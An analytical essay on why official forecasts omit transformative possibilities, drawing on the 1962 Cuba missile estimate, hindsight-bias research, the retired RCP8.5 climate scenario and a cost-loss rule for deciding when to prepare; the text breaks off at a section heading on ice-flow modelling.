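# Why official forecasts leave out transformative possibilities their authors have considered

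## How official forecasts are made and where a possibility can be lost

An official forecast is a statement about the future that an institution issues in its own name rather than in its writers' names. Budget offices, central banks, intelligence agencies, United Nations bodies and large companies all publish them. Usually somebody has asked for the forecast. Senior civilian and military officials, including congressional leaders, request National Intelligence Estimates, the most authoritative joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies, according to *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo from Harvard's Belfer Center. In other cases, the law requires one. Under the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must report every year on federal spending and revenues so that the House and Senate budget committees can set broad policy, as CBO explains in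 its guide to the budget baseline. Congress also uses the figures to decide whether a new bill falls under its budget-enforcement rules.

### Forecasts, projections, baselines and scenarios

People use "forecast" for several kinds of statement that commit the forecaster to different things. In the strict sense, a forecast states what the forecaster expects to happen. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), five groups, from academic economists to the general public, answered questions about the US economy, and the median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent. A conditional forecast states what the forecaster expects if a particular event happens. Experts in the same study expected growth of around 4 percent if AI systems soon surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. An expert can give this second number without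 believing that AI will advance that quickly.

A projection works out the consequences of a set of assumptions that its authors do not vouch for. Climate scientists, for instance, simulate how the climate would respond to an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions. The Joint Research Centre's *Climate projection*, using a definition from the UN climate panel, the IPCC, distinguishes projections from predictions by this dependence on an assumed path.

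A baseline is the single projected path that a forecast treats as its central case. In its February 2026 baseline, CBO (2026) projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP to 120 percent in 2036 if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. The agency states in its *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* that such figures are "not intended to be a prediction of budgetary outcomes", but a reader who sees only the 120 percent figure could mistake it for one.

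A scenario is a course of events that its authors present as possible, with or without a probability. The IPCC glossary defines scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* presents four scenarios, all with worse economic conditions than the agency's 2026 baseline. They add between $166 billion and $379 billion to a ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion, an increase of less than 2 percent.

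None of the four is close to being a transformative possibility, meaning a development that would overturn the assumptions on which the rest of the forecast rests. Whether a development is transformative therefore depends on the forecast. In 2004 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US estimates, published a long-range report on the world of 2020. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* recounts that the council recognised that a pandemic or a major terrorist attack could slow or stop globalization, yet generally wrote about growing interconnectedness as irreversible. A halt to globalization was transformative for that report because so much else in it assumed that globalization would continue. The IPCC's category of "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" overlaps with this one but is based on a low or poorly known probability and the size of the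 impact, whereas a transformative possibility can be likely, and can be welcome.

Exclusion means leaving out of the published forecast, or out of its summary, a possibility that the authors had considered.

### The stages

Most official forecasts go through seven stages: choosing what to consider, setting the scope and horizon, collecting judgments, drafting, coordination and review, writing the summary, and release. A possibility can be lost at any stage.

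The terms of reference for a US intelligence estimate determine what it will consider. One senior officer drafts them, setting out the key questions, who will write the estimate and by when, and circulates them to the agencies for comment. A possibility that answers none of those questions is left out unless someone pushes to add it later. The preface to the 2021 edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, a series that looked about two decades ahead, is unusually open about this stage. It describes the challenge of choosing which issues to cover and "which ones to leave out". The Council built the first part on demographics, environment, economics and technology, partly because it could offer projections there "with a reasonable degree of confidence". This rule is sensible, but it favours slow, measurable change over abrupt change. The Council partly made up for this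 with five scenarios at the end, intended to widen the range of futures that readers had in mind.

A forecast's scope and time horizon can exclude a possibility before anyone has judged how likely it is. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must produce by law, covers threats "primarily during the next year". It includes something that may arrive in four years only if attention now would help prevent it. CBO's baseline leaves out the effects of spending bills that the House and Senate passed after 14 January 2026. The IPCC likewise limited the scope of its 2007 sea-level ranges, leaving out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow.

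Forecasters then collect judgments. CBO (2026) draws on commercial forecasting services, economists inside and outside government, and a standing panel of advisers. The Global Trends team talked to academics, African civil society organisations, Asian business leaders and high school students in Washington. Wide consultation makes it more likely that somebody will raise an odd possibility. But that person is then one among hundreds, and a median or a summary of the general view will leave the possibility out.

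A possibility can also be lost in drafting, when analysts build assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty in them. The Senate Intelligence Committee called this "layering" after finding it in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. If five independent judgments are each 90 percent likely to be right, there is only a 59 percent chance that all five are right. Drafters who write the fifth as though the other four were settled unintentionally leave out the 41 percent chance that at least one of the five is wrong.

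During coordination, the bodies that must agree to a text negotiate it. For a US estimate, agency representatives go through the draft line by line and assign a level of confidence to each key judgment, then the agency heads review and approve the whole. The Belfer Center memo warns of "lowest common denominator" language and of groupthink. The formal remedy is dissent, a disagreement recorded in the published text and attributed to those who hold it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* notes that the law requires estimates to include alternate views only "whenever the Council considers appropriate". In the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, the differing agency views were in the body of the text, where a hurried reader is more likely to see them than in a footnote.

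This coordination has recently declined. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, which reduced the number of reports that combine the agencies' views. According to one official, the CIA has resumed co-authoring some of them in recent months. With fewer joint reports, agencies bargain less over wording, but they also have fewer places to record disagreements.

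Busy readers often stop at the summary. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, the Senate committee concluded that "most of the major key judgments" in the 2002 Iraq estimate overstated the underlying intelligence reporting or lacked support in it. The committee compared the judgments with the raw reporting, not with the body of the estimate, so its finding concerns doubt that was lost somewhere between the reporting and the judgments.

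An institution can withhold an entire forecast at the release stage. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the group that wrote Global Trends and stopped the edition it had already drafted. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* announcing the decision accused the draft's writers of violating professional standards to push a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials gave The New York Times a different explanation: the draft's treatment of climate change was an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda.

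### Five cases that look alike

When an event takes an institution by surprise, critics tend to say that the forecasters "missed" it. The word covers five different histories.

The authors may never have thought of the event. Defense One lists Russia's interference in American and European elections among the things the 2004 authors failed to envision. That may well be right, but readers cannot tell from the published text alone whether a missing idea never came up or was considered and dropped.

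Forecasters may have considered a possibility and rejected it for stated reasons. The same authors wrote that the prospect of Moscow reasserting control over former Soviet states "seems improbable", and they thought Russia's demographic and public-health problems would limit its role in the world. The US estimate of September 1962 that judged Soviet missiles in Cuba unlikely is another example. A possibility that the authors mention only to dismiss counts as excluded, since nothing else in the forecast allows for it.

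Such a rejection may be correct even if the event later happens, because events with a 5 percent probability happen about one time in twenty. Including a possibility proves little about the authors' foresight, because the 2004 report also included a military confrontation over Taiwan and a sovereign Palestinian state, neither of which happened by 2020.

Authors may also consider a possibility and drop it without stating why. The cancelled edition of Global Trends is close to this. The director's office gave a reason for rejecting the draft as a whole but none for rejecting any particular possibility in it, so an outsider cannot tell which possibilities, if any, had weak support.

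A possibility can also be lost after it enters a forecast, through readers as much as authors. It may appear in the body but not the summary, or appear prominently and have no effect. In his column *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar credits earlier editions of Global Trends with identifying global pandemics years ahead. Showing that officials ignored the warning would require separate evidence about the officials. When officials do ignore a forecast, its form may be part of the reason. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts in part because they cannot learn from a bare probability whether any action of theirs would change it.

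| Case | Exclusion? | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Never thought of | No | No trace in the terms of reference, drafts, consultation notes or dissents |
| Considered and rejected for stated reasons | Yes, perhaps a correct one | The reasons, in the published text or in a dated internal paper |
| Considered and dropped without stated reasons | Yes | An early draft with the passage, a later one without it, and no note explaining the change |
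| Kept in the body, lost from the summary | Yes | The published document |
| Published but ignored by readers | No | The published document, with minutes or testimony from its readers |

Drafts are the best of these materials, though they show when a possibility was removed more reliably than why. Recorded dissents are written at the time and name the dissenter, but they exist only where an institution allows them and someone thought the disagreement worth pursuing. Testimony and interviews can explain motives, but people give them afterwards, when the outcome is known.

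### What hindsight does to the evidence

In a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment (Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the surprise at Pearl Harbor strongly influenced this work.

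Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read no ending. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four read a false ending. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome from the information in the passage. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, and in all 24 comparisons the students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than those who had read no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The mean estimate for a British victory was 33.8 percent among students who read no ending and 57.2 percent among those who read that the British had won.

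Being told that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the multiplier was larger for outcomes that had looked less likely beforehand. This makes it harder to judge fairly whether a forecast should have left out a transformative possibility, since authors often omit such possibilities because they look improbable. Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. On a seven-point scale, students who were not told the outcome gave a relevance rating of 4.28 to the remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while students who were told that the British had won gave it 5.78. An investigator who searches old files for missed warnings is likewise judging relevance after learning the outcome.

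Fischhoff's other two experiments largely rule out explaining the shift as reasonable learning from the outcome, such as treating a Gurka victory as evidence of the Gurkas' strength. In one, 80 students had to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and the difference was still 9.2 points. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an ending guessed probabilities for it that were 8.7 points higher, on average, than those who had read none. An inquiry faces the same task when it asks what forecasters should have seen before their forecast failed. Fischhoff concluded that it is "both unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people who erred in a fallible system without admitting that the system is fallible.

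Students reading a paragraph about Nepal are in a very different position from a Senate committee with the files, and the replication record is mixed. The register in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts. One from 2021, with 890 participants, reproduced the experiment in which people try to disregard the outcome and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The register lists the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. It is reasonable to assume for now that hindsight bias exists, but we don't know how large it is in a real inquiry.

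Memory can also distort what forecasters say in interviews. Before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had students estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each visit. Afterwards they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates. When the second questionnaire came two weeks after the first, 67 percent of students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84 percent did. The students showed a much weaker tendency to remember giving lower probabilities to events they believed had not happened. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's in-house research centre, adds that the result fits the experience of intelligence analysts, who rarely appear very surprised by events they have been following.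 A forecaster interviewed years after a shock may therefore sincerely remember a warning that nobody on the team gave much weight. An investigator who relies on that memory will report that the team considered the possibility and left it out, when it had barely come up.

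## Deciding whether an unprecedented event deserves a place in the forecast

In September 1962, US analysts writing an estimate on the Soviet arms build-up in Cuba considered whether Moscow would put nuclear missiles on the island. They decided that it probably would not, largely because it had never done such a thing, but missiles were already arriving. This exclusion is easier to judge than most because the estimate survives, as do the dated cables in which the director of the CIA argued with the analysts while they were writing it, so nobody has to rely on memory. Climate scientists had the opposite problem with RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions that many people kept treating as the likely future for years after critics called it implausible. A sensible rule for including unprecedented events in a forecast has to handle both cases.

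### The estimate of 19 September 1962

Between mid-July and early September 1962, about 70 ships brought Soviet weapons and construction equipment to Cuba. That was three to four times the total for the first half of the year, according to a 2012 Hoover Institution essay by Amy Zegart, a scholar of US intelligence. President Kennedy twice publicly warned Moscow against placing offensive weapons in Cuba. On 19 September the United States Intelligence Board, which approved the agencies' joint estimates, issued Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*.

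The CIA (1992) later published the estimate's five conclusions in a volume of documents on the Cuban missile crisis. The analysts thought that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They thought Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. They also granted that medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles would bring the Soviet Union "considerable military advantage". But they judged that deploying those missiles or building a submarine base would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date and with Soviet policy as they understood it. They thought the submarine base was the more likely of the two.

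The body of the estimate gave reasons. Moscow had never put such weapons even in its satellite states. Missiles in Cuba would be hard to command and control, and would need conspicuously more Soviet personnel. Soviet leaders would almost certainly know that the move would provoke a dangerous American reaction. This was the fourth estimate in nine months to reassure readers about a Soviet military threat from Cuba. The January estimate, which covered the next 20 years, had called Soviet bases unlikely "for some time to come". Khrushchev decided to send the missiles in May or June, and the first ones reached the island in early September.

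The analysts had no report of that decision, but they had many reports from refugees and agents who said they had seen missiles. John McCone, the CIA's director, later said there were 3,500 such reports before the crisis, nearly all of them badly wrong. He considered only eight reasonably valid in retrospect, while the president's intelligence advisory board counted 35. In September, aerial photographs repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong, so the analysts had good reason to discount what those observers reported. The photographs had limits too. The analysts believed that about 4,000 Soviet military personnel were in Cuba, when there were 41,900. They expected missiles to come with a large number of Soviet soldiers, and those soldiers were there, but American intelligence did not learn how many for another 25 years.

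McCone reached the right answer in a different way. On 29 August a U-2 spy flight revealed that the Soviets were building anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba. McCone was on honeymoon in France and followed events through daily cables. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, he concluded that such a costly air defence made sense only if Moscow meant to hide something behind it, and he pressed for more reconnaissance flights. In a cable of 10 September, quoted in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, he added that the defences seemed to exceed those Moscow had given most of its satellite states. The next day his deputy, Marshall Carter, replied that the CIA's Board of National Estimates still considered other explanations more reasonable.

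McCone made his fullest argument in the State Department's *Telegram 23209 to McCone, September 16* (1962), which he sent, although the title names him as the recipient. He had seen American missiles in Britain and Italy, and he could picture a Soviet unit becoming operational within hours of clearing a site and pouring a modest concrete pad. Once Cuba could stop overflights, the United States might not detect the preparations. He did not want to be "overly alarming", but he thought the agency had to keep the government informed of the danger of a surprise. He asked the analysts for their best estimate and the "alternative situations which might evolve".

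The reply, which the State Department files as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, assured McCone that the draft discussed the missiles in detail and judged them unlikely because of the risk of American intervention. None of the five conclusions mentions that the director of the CIA disagreed. On 20 September he objected again, arguing that Moscow might take unexpected risks to get an offensive base because it would provide such a strong bargaining position elsewhere. Kennedy's advisers later complained that McCone had left town without warning the president. The CIA's *Photo Gap Delayed Discovery* calls this "demonstrably false" but concedes that his cables from France probably had less effect than being in Washington would have had.

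A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October. The analysts knew the next day that they had been wrong.

### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that produced the estimate. He defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), which first appeared in a classified journal and remains one of the most careful arguments for leaving an unprecedented event out of a forecast's main judgment.

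Kent distinguishes three kinds of statement in an estimate. Some are plain facts. Others are judgments about things that somebody knows but the analysts do not, such as how many bombers the Soviet Union has. The rest are judgments about things that nobody knows yet, such as what a government will decide next year. No method gets this last kind right every time, so an occasional error does not show that the method is bad.

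He then denies that the analysts ignored evidence. The CIA's inspector general had found eight reports that might have pointed to offensive missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them should have "stopped the clock", but none arrived before the analysts finished. Without direct evidence, they had relied on indirect signs. The weapons arriving in Cuba looked like a formidable defence for Castro. Soviet leaders had moved cautiously through earlier crises, and they must have noticed how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba. Kent writes that the pattern of Soviet policy "shouted out its negative" when the analysts asked whether Moscow would take so large a risk in the place where Americans would tolerate it least.

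Kent rejects two easier courses that were open to the estimators. They could have listed what the Soviets might do without making a judgment, which would have kept them out of trouble but given planners nothing to work with. Or they could have written a "worst case" estimate, listing every harmful thing the adversary was capable of and warning that it might do them all. Such an estimate protects its writer from being accused later of failing to warn. But Kent thought readers might tire of false alarms and ignore a real danger, or believe the warning and be frightened into doing nothing or adopting a drastically wrong policy. Institutions still use this false-alarm objection to justify leaving out improbable events.

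Critics also asked why Kent's office had not corrected the estimate in early October, when better reports were coming in. Kent answered that the new reports would have justified only a softer phrase than "highly unlikely", plus a sentence or two about a new uncertainty and a possible threat. He doubted that this would have made senior officials act urgently, since they were already receiving the raw reports through a separate daily service. His office reopened an estimate only when the subject was important and firm new evidence pointed to a significant change. Otherwise it would have been revising its estimates almost every day.

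Finally, Kent argues that analysts can usually predict a foreign leader because the leader is sane, consults advisers, knows the country's interests and is well informed. When a leader does something that looks suicidal, analysts without hard evidence will get it wrong. Kent sums up the error as "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Khrushchev had to back down on 28 October, and Kent took this as a kind of vindication because the analysts had been right about how the United States would react.

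### How much of the defence survives

Michael Douglas Smith, writing in the same CIA journal four decades later, accepts part of this account. In *The Perils of Analysis* (2007), he notes that the analysts raised the right question and discussed an alternative to their main judgment. His main complaint is that nobody seems to have checked the assumption that Moscow understood how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. If the analysts had written that assumption down, they might have qualified their prediction, and Washington might have told the Soviets plainly how it felt. Khrushchev, Smith adds, had calculated that the missiles would deter American intervention once they were operational, which the analysts had apparently not considered.

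That weakens Kent's claim that Khrushchev's choice was too irrational to foresee. The estimate's first conclusion was that Moscow wanted to deter an American attack on Castro. Long-range missiles are a stronger deterrent than anti-aircraft guns, and Kent admits that the analysts did not take their reasoning that far. Raymond Garthoff, in a study of US intelligence in the crisis, traces the failed prediction mainly to a lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that the agencies underrated how much the deployment was meant for defence and deterrence. The gamble went badly for Khrushchev, but an analyst could have described his reasoning in September.

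Zegart goes further, arguing in the Hoover Institution essay that warning analysts are supposed to pay special attention to anomalies, and that the summer of 1962 was full of them. The Soviets had never given Cuba nearly this much military aid. The analysts reported the change but concluded that Soviet policy "remains fundamentally unaltered". Apart from large numbers of troops, they named nothing that would change their minds, and they did not tell readers to look out for missiles. She also thinks the evidence was better than Kent allowed. Only a few of the 3,500 reports were good, but the ratio was worse before 11 September 2001, when she counts only 23 signals of a major al-Qaeda attack in two years, amid vastly more noise. She thinks the larger problem was the agencies' organisation, which scattered the good reports and, according to *Failing History*, CISAC's summary of her work, favoured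 consensus and consistency over dissent.

Her comparison of ratios weakens Kent's case less than it seems to. By his account, the few good reports would have come too late for the September deadline even if the agencies had shared them well. He was right that the evidence did not justify predicting missiles. McCone had a hunch and an argument from cost, and the hunch looks stronger in hindsight. Kent was also right that a list of everything an enemy could do is little use to a planner.

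But McCone had asked the analysts for their best estimate and a description of a specific danger, not for such a list. He also gave them a reason to suspect that danger and a way to check for it. Kent's sketch of an October revision, with a softer phrase and a sentence about a possible threat, is close to what McCone wanted in September. Kent dismissed it because it would not have produced urgent action, but extra reconnaissance flights required much less than that.

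Kent's division of knowledge also weakens his argument. Moscow had decided to send the missiles months before 19 September, and some had landed by then. Their presence was a fact that the analysts did not know but that photographs could establish, rather than a question about the future that nobody could answer. The analysts could reasonably use precedent to judge what they were likely to find, but it was a weak reason to look less hard.

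### RCP8.5, a worst case that people took for a forecast

Kent's worry about false alarms looks stronger in climate science. In 2011 researchers published four "representative concentration pathways" for use in climate models, covering the range of scenarios in the literature. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. It assumed no climate policy and a huge expansion of coal. According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), it was extreme even among scenarios without climate policy, at around the 90th percentile.

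Many users called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as though it described where the world was heading. Hausfather and colleagues put this down partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) quotes Detlef van Vuuren, who led the design of the 2011 scenarios, as saying that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". The label spread well beyond research papers. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) defends high-end scenarios but concedes that banks and consultants used the later generation of projections as real predictions, and that people planning for adaptation often assumed specific pathways were the most likely.

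Critics had objected to RCP8.5 for years. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi called the fivefold growth in coal use that it required "exceptionally unlikely". In January 2020 Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think the point very substantive. Later that year *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020) took the dispute to a leading journal, where *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) answered that the scenario was "neither problematic nor misleading". *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) called the episode a failure of self-correction in science.

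The change came with a new set of seven scenarios, which climate modellers will run for the next IPCC assessment. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. In their High scenario, governments roll back existing policies, while in their Medium scenario policies stay as they were in 2025. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

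| Scenario | CO2 emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 126 | about 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High (new) | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium (new) | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |

RCP8.5 reaches 4.9°C in the same model. The bottom of the range also moved, and no scenario in the new set keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

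Van Vuuren told Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that retiring the 8.5 scenario was not a foregone conclusion and that some researchers had expected a higher top scenario. The committee decided that the 8.5 level was too extreme to be useful to policymakers. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgment and acknowledge that the real future could fall outside their range. They also acknowledge that the world burns considerably more fossil fuel in their High scenario than today's known reserves contain, though less than estimates of total resources.

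People disagree about whether RCP8.5 was plausible before it was retired. Chris Smith, one of the designers, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible by curbing emissions. Roger Pielke, in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, replies that it was never plausible. He argues that its designers chose the level of warming pollution first and then had to find an economy that would produce it. That economy burned about five times the proven reserves of coal, turned coal into liquid fuel to replace oil, and required the long fall in solar power prices to slow. The energy analyst Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, says it became implausible in 2006, when China set a target for using energy more efficiently.

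Hausfather and colleagues estimated how much of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and the path implied by current policies came from real progress in policy and technology. They compared current policies with the average of many scenarios without climate policy, which reach about 3.5°C by 2100, and attributed roughly 0.7°C of the gap to progress. The other 1.0°C or so was never likely to happen. They warn that nobody can observe the world without climate policy, and their comparison scenarios already include some of the fall in clean energy costs, so 0.7°C may be a little low. It is still a better answer than crediting progress with all of the gap or none of it. Pielke's points about coal explain why RCP8.5 was a poor central case in 2011, but emissions had grown by 30 percent in the previous decade, so some high-growth scenario belonged in the set.

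Retiring the scenario also does not rule out the warming that people associated with it, because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than the central estimate indicates. Hausfather calculates that even on the Medium path, the chance of warming reaching 4°C is around 3 percent by 2100 and about 25 percent by 2150. On the High path, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is around 60 percent.

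RCP8.5 was also useful. Schmidt points out that modellers needed it to study warming of 3°C or 4°C, because too few models got that warm under milder scenarios, and that it helped with ice sheets, which the standard climate models do not yet fully include. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, compares worst-case scenarios to insurance, which people buy against outcomes they do not expect. But she also told Harvey that scientists' reluctance to attach likelihoods had made RCP8.5 easy to misunderstand. The new set has the same weakness. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not business as usual and that they expect it to be less likely than the middle scenarios, but they decline to give probabilities because the field does not agree on the choices involved in estimating them.

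In May 2025 a White House order cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science, and a year later President Trump celebrated the scenario's retirement by declaring the projections "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" This is weak evidence that the false alarm cost climate science its audience, as Kent would have predicted, because the administration opposed climate policy anyway. Kent also feared that readers would believe a warning and overreact, and the banks and planners who mistook a worst case for a prediction are a better example of that. They could make that mistake because the scenario came without a probability.

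### When a reader should prepare

Kent asked whether the evidence supported a prediction of missiles, but a reader deciding whether to prepare needs to weigh the probability of the event against the resources preparation would require and the losses it would prevent.

Let C be the cost of preparing, which the reader pays whether or not the event happens. Let L be the loss that preparing avoids if it does happen, and let p be the probability of the event. A reader who prepares pays C. A reader who does not prepare loses L with probability p, for an expected loss of p × L. Preparing is the cheaper choice when

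p × L > C, or p > C/L.

A reader gains on average by preparing when the event's probability is above the ratio C/L, which is the reader's threshold. If preparing costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent. At a probability of 5 percent, doing nothing has an expected cost of 2.5, so preparing saves the reader 1.5 on average. At 1 percent, doing nothing has an expected cost of only 0.5, so the reader should not prepare. L includes only the damage that preparing prevents. If a flood would cost 100 and a wall would prevent half of that, L is 50.

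Under this rule, a forecast should not leave out an event just because it is unlikely. Suppose that "highly unlikely" in September 1962 meant 5 percent, and that the expected harm from more U-2 flights over Cuba, including the risk of losing an aircraft, was 2 percent of the harm from an undetected missile base. The flights were then worth making, even though the analysts were right to expect no missiles.

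A lack of precedent matters only through its effect on p, and it often lowers p less than people assume. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule that works as a rough guide. If an event has failed to happen on n comparable occasions, and nothing else is known about it, its probability on the next occasion is 1/(n + 2). That is about 7 percent after 12 occasions and 2 percent after 48, and the Soviet Union had had far fewer than 48 chances to put missiles beside the United States. Kent's analysts did know other things, including Moscow's reasons for caution, so their probability could reasonably have been below Laplace's. But the lower figure would have had to rest on those reasons, and one of them was the unchecked assumption that Smith identified.

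If preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 2 percent, a reader who prepares at every 5 percent warning will benefit on average, even though 19 out of 20 warnings will be false alarms. Someone who judges the forecaster by those false alarms will conclude that the warnings were worthless. Authors know that readers judge this way, which is one reason they may require a much higher probability before including an event than readers would before wanting to hear about it.

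It also shows what went wrong with RCP8.5. Suppose a port authority is deciding whether to build for 4°C of warming by 2100. On the Medium path the probability is about 3 percent, so the port should build if its threshold is 2 percent but not if it is 10 percent. If its engineers mistake RCP8.5 for business as usual, they will put the probability above one half and approve projects that cost almost half of what they could save. Keeping the high scenario and stating its probability would have helped ports with either threshold. The 3 percent figure assumes Medium emissions, and an overall figure would need the scenario probabilities that the designers declined to give.

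### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the reader can put a number on p, that C and L are measured on the same scale, and that preparing does not change the probability of the event. The last assumption often fails when the danger comes from another government. A plain American warning in the summer of 1962 might have made the missile deployment less likely, while preparations to invade Cuba could have made it more likely, since Khrushchev feared an invasion. In Kent's example of a frightened policymaker who makes a drastically wrong decision, C is much larger than it looked.

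The most common difficulty is that the event's probability is unknown, but the reader only needs to know whether it is above or below their threshold for acting. If experts' estimates range from 5 to 30 percent, a reader with a threshold of 2 percent can act without deciding which expert is right. A range from 0.5 to 10 percent is harder because the threshold lies inside it. A reader who considers the two ends equally credible can average them to 5.25 percent and prepare, but that relies on a judgment about the experts that may be as unreliable as their estimates.

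Very large losses make this worse. If L is a million times C, the threshold is one in a million, and almost any frightening story that nobody can refute will pass, because people cannot reliably tell a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred million when they judge something that has never happened. The forecaster therefore needs a positive reason to think the event could occur, such as McCone's puzzle about the expensive air defences, before giving much weight to the size of the loss.

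The number of candidates is also a problem, because each threat looks worth a small precaution when a reader considers it alone. This is partly why Kent's worst-case estimate goes wrong. Part of the problem is bad arithmetic. If the possibilities exclude one another, at most 50 of them can each have a probability of 2 percent, so a list of 80 at that level must overstate some. Independent threats have no such limit, and a government may face far more dangers that pass the test than it can pay to prepare for. It then has to rank them, ideally by the loss that each unit of spending can be expected to prevent, p × L/C. A danger with a probability of 10 percent and an avoidable loss of 20 scores 2 if preparing costs 1. At the same cost, a danger with a probability of 3 percent and an avoidable loss of 200 scores 6. Drafters who cut the least likely dangers first would drop the second before the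 first, even though it deserves the space more.

Attention is limited in the same way as money, and it brings back the strongest part of Kent's argument. Suppose that each false alarm makes readers a little less likely to act on the next warning, at a cost of F. Preparing then pays only if p × L exceeds C + (1 − p) × F, which raises the threshold to

p > (C + F)/(L + F).

With C at 1 and L at 50, an F of 1 raises the threshold from 2 percent to about 4 percent. An F of 5 raises it to about 11 percent, which would exclude a 5 percent chance of missiles in Cuba. Kent's objection is therefore coherent, but its strength depends on the size of F, and he offered no evidence of how quickly readers tire. F also depends on how the forecaster phrases the warning. If no missiles appear, a reader who was told that there was a 5 percent chance, and that a few more flights would settle the question, has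 much less reason to feel misled than one who was told that missiles were coming.

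## Setting the scope when a possibility cannot be modelled

The analysts of 1962 left Soviet missiles out of their main judgment because they thought missiles unlikely. Forecasters can also leave out a possibility without judging how likely it is. This happens when they agree to publish only numbers from an accepted model, and no accepted model can represent the possibility that worries them.

The rule makes forecasts easier to check, because other researchers can rerun a model, question its assumptions and compare its output with observations. That is hard to do with a number a committee reached by discussion. The rule also makes it harder for authors to pick a figure that suits them. But a process missing from the model still gets a value in the forecast, usually zero or its last measured value. Forecasters also tend to take their range from the spread between models, so a process missing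 from all of them does not widen the range, and the models can agree closely and all be wrong.

The IPCC faced this problem when projecting sea-level rise in its 2007 report. A table in the summary for policymakers gives a range of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s across six emissions scenarios, under the heading "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The excluded changes were becoming more worrying because glaciers at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up.

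### Why ice flow is hard to model

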